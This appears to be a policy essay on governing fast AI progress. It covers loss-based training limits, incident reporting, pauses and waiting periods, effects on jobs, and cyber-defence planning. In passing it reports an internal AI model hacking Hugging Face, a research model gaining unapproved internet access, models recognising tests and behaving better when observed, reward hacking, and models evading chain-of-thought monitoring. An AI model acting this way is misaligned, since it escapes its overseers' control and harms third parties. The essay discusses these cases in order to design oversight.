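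Smaller steps between models would make such surprises less likely. Anderljung and colleagues listed "avoiding large jumps in capabilities between model generations" among the stricter standards that frontier developers might need. A developer could also test copies of a model saved during training to detect an ability while it is still developing. Developers can predict jumps by fine-tuning small models, but only a short way ahead, so increasing computation in smaller steps would keep them within that method's range. But computation is an imperfect measure of the size of a step when algorithms improve quickly.

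The remaining option is to base the margin on a quantity that changes smoothly even when particular skills do not. OpenAI's proposal to limit loss is an attempt to do this.

### A common limit on loss

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss "and other measurements". No developer would go past the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a monitor reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI expects current methods of checking models to get worse as loss falls, partly because models will recognise tests more often.

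Loss has advantages as a trigger. Like computation, it is available before reinforcement learning and before anyone uses the finished model, but it also reflects better algorithms and data. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by thezvi, writing in a personal capacity, thinks loss is a much better measure than computation, while doubting that it is exactly the right one. A limit on loss also doesn't require anyone to name the ability they are worried about, so developers could agree to stop before the window between 0.68 and 0.70 without knowing what will appear there.

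They would have to agree quickly. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI has an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732. At the pace METR measured for 2026, about 0.156 a year, the loss would fall to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 about seven weeks later. A company that measured every three months could go from above 0.70 to below 0.68 between two measurements.

Kaplan objects that a limit on loss would miss the effects of reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the capability index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that a model's loss indicates roughly the least it can do, not the most. This is a strong argument against using loss alone, but a weaker one against Pachocki's actual proposal, since Pachocki includes other measurements and concedes the same point about reasoning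 models.

Kaplan also expects companies to distort the measure once it limits them. A developer could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished product by adjusting the final stage of training, adding a second training objective or letting the test data differ in format from the training data. Customers don't buy a model for its loss, so a misleading figure would do the company almost no harm. But to look weaker on a general capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, which auditors could more easily catch.

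Kaplan's third worry is that a limit would push companies to use smaller base models and much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning exercises, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated checks for misbehaviour, where lower scores are better, its recent models scored as follows:

| Model, from smallest base model to largest | Misbehaviour score |
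|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The larger models behaved better, but four models from one company are little evidence. Kaplan also concedes that Fable 5.2 was the most aware of being tested, so its low score may partly reflect good behaviour under observation. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that models with lower loss can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but argues that the AI monitors will also improve.

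A common limit on loss would also be hard to set because Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different scales. Claude Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 can't be compared with GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761. A common limit would need a shared set of test data, which companies would have to keep out of their training data. Hindustan Times adds that rivals, and developers who publish their models' parameters, may not accept a shared limit.

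Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The combination would catch gains from reinforcement learning. But an index score is available only after that training, so it gives less warning than loss. An index that averages many tests can also hide a jump in one dangerous skill, so direct tests of evasion are a useful addition.

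### Reports after something goes wrong

Incident reporting rules don't depend on forecasting when a capability will arrive. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027 the RAISE Act will require large developers to do so within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Incident reports can reveal an ability that nobody thought to test for. The rules work if small incidents come before large ones and somebody notices the small ones, but they give no protection if the first serious incident is a catastrophe.

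In July 2026, an internal OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models and data sets. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ computation threshold alone had left the incident outside regulation. So a duty that needs no forecast can still fail if it applies only to models above such a threshold. Applying the duty to a company's whole operation, including small models it never releases, would be more reliable.

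Lawmakers may also find it easier to act after an incident. ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* discusses why the Hugging Face hack reached the public when years of warnings about extinction had not. But rules written after an incident will address what has already happened.

### Pauses, withdrawals and waiting periods in 2026

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing, although the order disclaims any licensing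 requirement.

Early access helps even when nobody predicted an ability, because officials can examine what the model can do. But 30 days is short compared with the six months a company might need to respond. A check before release also comes too late for a model that a company already uses internally, like the one that hacked Hugging Face. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so developers and the public can't easily tell which findings would lead to action.

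In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development if necessary. Their letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, did not ask for an immediate slowdown. By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted one, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

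OpenAI has paused some work after measuring a dangerous ability and some after an incident. Rodriguez reports that the company stopped its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a pause from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said the company needed better security and alignment first. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller-scale research continues, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

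Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait between finishing training on a model that advances the frontier and using that model to improve the next generation. Anthropic may still use the model for safety and security research during the wait. Amodei wants a law that sets such a wait at 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities and lets a government agency extend it.

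Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much time these measures buy:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days before dangerous abilities arrive |
| 14-day wait after every new frontier model | about 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it automates nearly all office work |
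| 60-to-90-day wait after every new model | about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively |

The pretraining delay gains so little time because it happens once and other research continues. The waits recur with every model, so they slow the loop in which each AI system helps build the next. The estimates come from a model of AI progress with very wide uncertainty, which Lifland thinks slightly understates the effect of the pretraining delay. He also wants a much longer slowdown than Anthropic does, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of Anthropic's measures.

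A delay is useful mainly for the work people do during it. Six weeks could matter if Anthropic's engineers fixed a serious security problem in that time, even if the delay postponed dangerous abilities by only three days. Lifland's figures don't measure that benefit.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work under its 14-day rule. The article accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already told investors in October that it was delaying a new base model by more than a month, and false statements to investors carry legal risk. Evaluators with the same access as employees could check more. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit them, though thezvi thinks the access so far falls short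 of the promise.

Amodei's proposed law would also let the government block the training or use of models that reach certain abilities without matching improvements in safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland would rather limit the computation that companies spend on AI research. Regulators would then rely less on judging what a particular model can do, and the limit would target the computation that Kaplan says still matters. But it would also slow harmless research, and inspectors would need to know what companies use their computers for.

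### The case against acting early

Acting early has drawbacks. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, warn that slowing AI could delay new cures for diseases and other large benefits. They accept that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, but think it less clear how far this would speed up progress or create severe risks. If it does neither, a strict rule would have delayed the benefits for nothing.

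Larger safety margins also cause more false alarms. Suppose testers watch 20 abilities, two of which would become dangerous. If the tests flag 90% of the dangerous abilities and 10% of the others, they will raise 1.8 correct alarms and 1.8 false ones on average. If the company lowers its triggers so that the tests flag 30% of the harmless abilities, they will raise 5.4 false alarms on average, and about three-quarters of all alarms will be false. If each alarm stops development for six months, the company will soon face pressure to ignore the alarms or raise the triggers.

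A rule can do harm even if the risk is real. Anderljung and colleagues warned against both overregulating and moving too slowly. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues worry about rules that put cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage, or that concentrate power in a few companies. They are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm. On ModelTalk, the writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, which would make any limit on it hard to enforce.

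Fist and colleagues conclude that governments should begin with measures that have few downsides if the risks never appear, such as requiring more openness about automated AI research and improving their own ability to understand it. They would also define in advance when automated research becomes too risky. Past that point, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI.

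The same reasoning suggests an early trigger for less disruptive measures and a late one for more disruptive measures. In the example with a dangerous level of 100 hours and a 3.6-month doubling time, a company could start building safeguards and switch to monthly tests at 18 hours. It would need to stop development only if a model came within one month's growth of the dangerous level, at about 82 hours, before the safeguards were ready. With a false alarm at 18 hours, the company would then lose some engineers' time instead of six months of progress. This works only for an ability that grows at roughly the expected rate. If a model could go from 18 hours to 100 in a single release, the company would have to finish the safeguards before training that model.

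## Planning for reasoning that is strong in some domains and weak in others

Most organisations can't set limits on AI models. A hospital network, a court service or a labour ministry has to decide on budgets, training and security while models are excellent at some kinds of reasoning and poor at others. Waiting until AI reasons well "in general" would be a mistake, because strong reasoning in a single domain can do a lot of good or harm.

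### Why one estimate of AI progress misleads

A benefits office using a model that succeeds in 30% of its attempts would get 70 of every 100 claims wrong. An attacker whose model succeeds equally often would have a 97% chance of breaking into at least one of ten organisations, if the attempts were independent. Mathematicians can also use a model that usually fails, because a proof checker can discard the wrong proofs with almost no effort. An ability therefore starts to matter earlier where users can tolerate failures and easily recognise successes than where every mistake hurts somebody.

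Software security went through this range in 2025. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) cites a study in which leading models wrote working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for known software flaws. Their success rate on a single attempt rose from below 10% to almost 30% that year. With five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would have risen from at most 41% to about 83%.

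Legal work has changed much less than exam results suggest. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this reveals little about its ability to practise law, because the exam mostly tests knowledge of the subject, which language models are good at recalling. Automating court filings would change the profession far more than automating the sorting of legal requests by area of law, but only the sorting has clear right answers.

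Faster work may not shorten legal disputes. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology warns of arms races in legal services. If AI halves the time needed to write a motion and each side files twice as many, the lawyers work as long as before and the judge has twice as much to read.

A national average hides these differences. Suppose AI makes 30% of a lawyer's work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The same work then takes the lawyer 27% less time, so output per hour rises to 1.37 times its previous level. If a security researcher gets the same speedup on 90% of their work, output per hour rises to 5.3 times its previous level. In a group of 99 lawyers and one security researcher, the average is 1.41 times. That figure is about right for the justice ministry, but it greatly understates the gain for the agency that defends the country's networks.

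### What strong results have meant for jobs

In May 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The prediction could still come true by 2030, but *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that new unemployment claims averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest on record.

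Only 25% of US establishments use AI, according to Census Bureau figures compiled by Goldman Sachs and reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. These figures don't measure how much each workplace uses AI, which can be very little. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours, according to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite.

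Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers lay off about 1.6 million people a month, so these cuts are roughly 0.3% of the total. The count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that companies don't refill, and some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. It is also too erratic to show a trend. A separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October, and IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) reports a rebound to 20,992 in November.

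An OECD survey found that employers using AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut it, according to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026). Growing companies may be quicker to buy new tools, so this doesn't show that AI creates jobs.

Even a very strong ability need not eliminate an occupation. Amodei has since pointed out that if AI automates 90% of a job, people can do the other 10%. Each worker would then produce ten times as much, so employment would hold steady only if customers wanted ten times as much. If they wanted four times as much, 60% of the jobs would disappear. The effect on jobs depends on demand as well as on what the model can do, and demand differs between, say, software and tax returns.

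### Why weak results are not a reason to relax

Employers can stop hiring without laying anyone off, so a lack of layoffs doesn't mean that nothing has changed. The Stanford study *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, revised 2026) used payroll records covering millions of US workers through June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations.

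Search Engine Journal's *The Junior Hiring Gap Your 2027 Marketing Budget Should Name* (2026) reports that since November 2022, employment of young workers has fallen by about 11% in occupations more exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the others. That is a relative gap of about 19% (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81), which comes mostly from reduced hiring. The gap roughly halves when the researchers control for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI, so they call the results descriptive and not proof that AI is the cause.

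Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no unusual rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. The two results are compatible because employment in an exposed occupation can fall without unemployment rising, for example when graduates who can't find work as programmers take jobs in shops. Fairlie and Wu still found no significant increase when they also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

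Job losses could also come suddenly even if AI improves steadily. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. Goldman Sachs therefore expects AI to displace more workers when the economy slows, and one of its economists estimates the eventual total at up to 9% of workers. The bank doesn't forecast a recession in 2027, so by that reasoning, next year's job figures may look reassuring regardless of what AI can do by then.

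Lists of things AI can't do have also become outdated quickly. Karnofsky gives the example of image recognition, where the best system in 2010 got 28.2% of test images wrong and the better of two human annotators got 5.1% wrong. AI passed that annotator within five years. In speech recognition, AI got more than 15% of words wrong in 2011, compared with 5 to 6% for people, and closed the gap by 2017. These were tests of basic skills, and a high score did not always mean that AI matched people in practice. But a planner who had treated either weakness as permanent would have been wrong within a few years.

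The opposite mistake is to assume that every weakness will disappear on the same schedule. Bengio et al. noted in 2025 that leading systems succeeded less than 40% of the time on realistic workplace tests such as simulated customer service. The same systems were then making rapid progress on mathematics. Those systems are now old, so planners should rerun such tests instead of relying on the 2025 scores.

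### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI abilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Governments that act too early may lock in ineffective or harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

The report's history illustrates the problem. The first edition came out in January 2025. By October the team thought a yearly report was too slow and published an update. By then, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25%. The second edition, in February 2026, used evidence published before December 2025, so it could not cover the wave of mathematical results later that year.

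AI companies faced the same dilemma over biological weapons. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards because they could neither prove nor rule out that the models would help somebody make such weapons. This was a compromise between withholding the models and releasing them as usual.

One way to choose precautions is to compare their cost with the expected loss they would prevent. If a precaution costs $100 million and would prevent a loss of $2 billion, it is worth taking when the chance of that loss is above 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations for catastrophic risks, because there are no similar past events to base a probability on and experts' estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more. That objection is strong when the decision depends on the exact probability, but it matters less for cheap precautions. If the precaution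 cost $2 million, it would be worth taking when the chance was above 0.1%, so a government could be very unsure of the probability and still be confident about the decision.

Some measures also produce the missing evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on how criminals actually use AI, and to consider how any AI policy would affect the evidence available. Giving a rule an expiry date would reduce the risk of making a mistake permanent, but it would also give companies a reason to wait for the rule to expire.

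### Relying on slow adoption and building resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electricity for almost 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners first had to redesign whole factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of a method from innovation, which is its use in products, and diffusion, which is the spread of those products. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, applies this to law. A better language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

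Hospitals have reason to be cautious about AI, and this caution slows adoption. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in testing relied partly on the doctor's own diagnosis.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most careful institutions. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without a formal hospital purchase, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor counter that such surveys include mundane uses. In an American Medical Association survey, only about 12% of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion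 on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys of doctors asked different questions, so neither settles how much medical judgement has changed.

The group's stronger argument is that AI companies, governments and armed forces could adopt AI quickly, and that they matter more than the average firm. If AI improves AI research, slow adoption by law firms won't hold that research back. Narayanan and Kapoor think obstacles outside the technology would still limit its effects, but they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

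The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* doesn't rely on slow adoption for protection against attacks, because an attacker can do harm without reorganising a company first. It recommends resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers took down major shopping sites. Software makers responded by paying people to report flaws, testing programs automatically and distributing fixes faster, and governments did not restrict access to computers.

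Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measures that help however AI develops, including early warning systems, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government. Other measures, such as encouraging open release of models, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They accept that governments should be ready to reverse these. Resilience is hard to build in practice because it needs many agencies to spend money and cooperate. They admit that the US government has done little of this, and that restricting a few AI companies is politically easier.

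### Using the time before an ability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner suggests using the time between when a leading model first shows a dangerous ability and when anyone can get it. She calls this gap an adaptation buffer. It exists because the first model with an ability is expensive to build and later ones are much cheaper. If the cost of reproducing an ability starts at $100 million and falls to a sixth of its previous level each year, it is below $500,000 after three years.

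*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly argues for preparing society to complement changes to what AI systems can do. Toner's examples for cybersecurity include training the companies that run critical infrastructure, building new defensive tools with the best models and planning how to recover from a major attack. Governments can also lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release for a limited time or forecasting a dangerous ability earlier, for example by measuring how much a model helps novices.

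The buffer may be shorter than Toner hoped. She wrote that an ability requiring a world-class computing cluster at first often runs on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that openly downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. Both can be right, because an attacker can use rented servers to run a model too large for a home computer.

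A new technique can remove the buffer. Toner worries about methods that suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, as reinforcement learning suddenly improved models' reasoning. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, so such an improvement would reach attackers and defenders at once. Toner writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil.

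### Planning for an abrupt change

The AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years. It forecasts a continuous but very steep rise in capabilities. If the rise is too fast for planners to respond to, it is as bad for them as a sudden jump.

Some people who take this view want to stop dangerous abilities from spreading at all. Toner describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to track advanced chips, secure models' parameters and build in safeguards against misuse. She thinks it can't contain a given ability for long, because governments would have to monitor ever smaller computers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that relying on one barrier leaves people badly prepared when it fails. Both objections concern misuse, so they don't show that adaptation would help against a system that escapes human control, and Toner doubts that it would.

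An organisation can plan for an abrupt change without such restrictions, by writing its emergency procedures in advance and deciding who may order a shutdown. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, US markets adopted new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. Circuit breakers respond to the fall itself, so nobody has to forecast its cause.

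### An example: a cyber-defence agency

Imagine a national agency that helps hospitals, power companies and local governments defend their networks. It would learn little from a general index of AI progress, but it could track four specific signs:

| Sign | Public evidence so far | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models can exploit known flaws | Almost 30% success on one attempt in 2025 | A list of exposed systems, faster repairs, tested backups |
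| Leading models find flaws nobody knew about | 7 confirmed for GPT-4.1, 22 for GPT-5 | Staff to sort and fix reports, AI scans of hospitals and utilities |
| An AI agent carries out a whole attack | An internal OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 | Early access to new models, drills for working offline |
| Downloadable models can do the same | Open models are months behind | Isolation of systems that nobody can repair, emergency staff on call |

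An agency that waited for the sign in each row before starting that row's preparations would finish too late, so the slowest preparations have to start first, even if the agency needs them last. Suppose downloadable models reach the third row in April 2027, nine months after the Hugging Face attack, and that speeding up repairs at every hospital takes 18 months. An agency that started in July 2025, when models were getting better at exploiting known flaws, would finish in January 2027. One that starts in December 2026 would finish in June 2028, more than a year late.

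Faster repairs are worth the effort whether AI improves gradually or suddenly. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, and every organisation that hasn't installed the fix is exposed once they have a working exploit. The table shows the number of days of exposure for each flaw, in an invented example:

| Time attackers need to write an exploit | Exposure if repairs take 60 days | Exposure if repairs take 10 days |
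|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 0 days |
| 15 days | 45 days | 0 days |
| 3 days | 57 days | 7 days |

If progress is gradual, the agency moves down the table one row at a time, and faster repairs help from the start. If one new model takes attackers straight from the first row to the last, faster repairs still cut the exposure by almost 90%. Tested backups are equally useful in both cases, because a hospital can restore its records however the attacker got in. AI scans are too, as long as defenders use the best models before attackers have equally good ones. But if the scans find three times as many flaws, there are three times as many to fix, and a hospital without enough technicians will end up with a longer list of known but unrepaired flaws.

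Other measures depend on whether progress is gradual or sudden. A five-year programme to train security analysts suits gradual progress but would come too late for a jump. Permanently disconnecting hospitals from outside networks would protect them against a jump, but would make everyday care worse for years if no jump came. The agency could instead prepare to disconnect hospitals, rehearse it twice a year and do it only during an attack. It should also test models with many attempts per target, since attackers can try again and a single-attempt score would understate the threat.

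A labour ministry could track the hiring of people in their early twenties by occupation, since announced layoffs are a poor guide, and have retraining and income support ready before the next recession. A benefits office could keep a thousand closed cases whose correct outcome it knows and run every new model on them. If a model got 5% wrong, the office would know the true error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, and it could check whether the mistakes fell on one group of claimants before using the model on live cases. New York City apparently released its chatbot for businesses without adequate testing, and the chatbot told owners to break the law.
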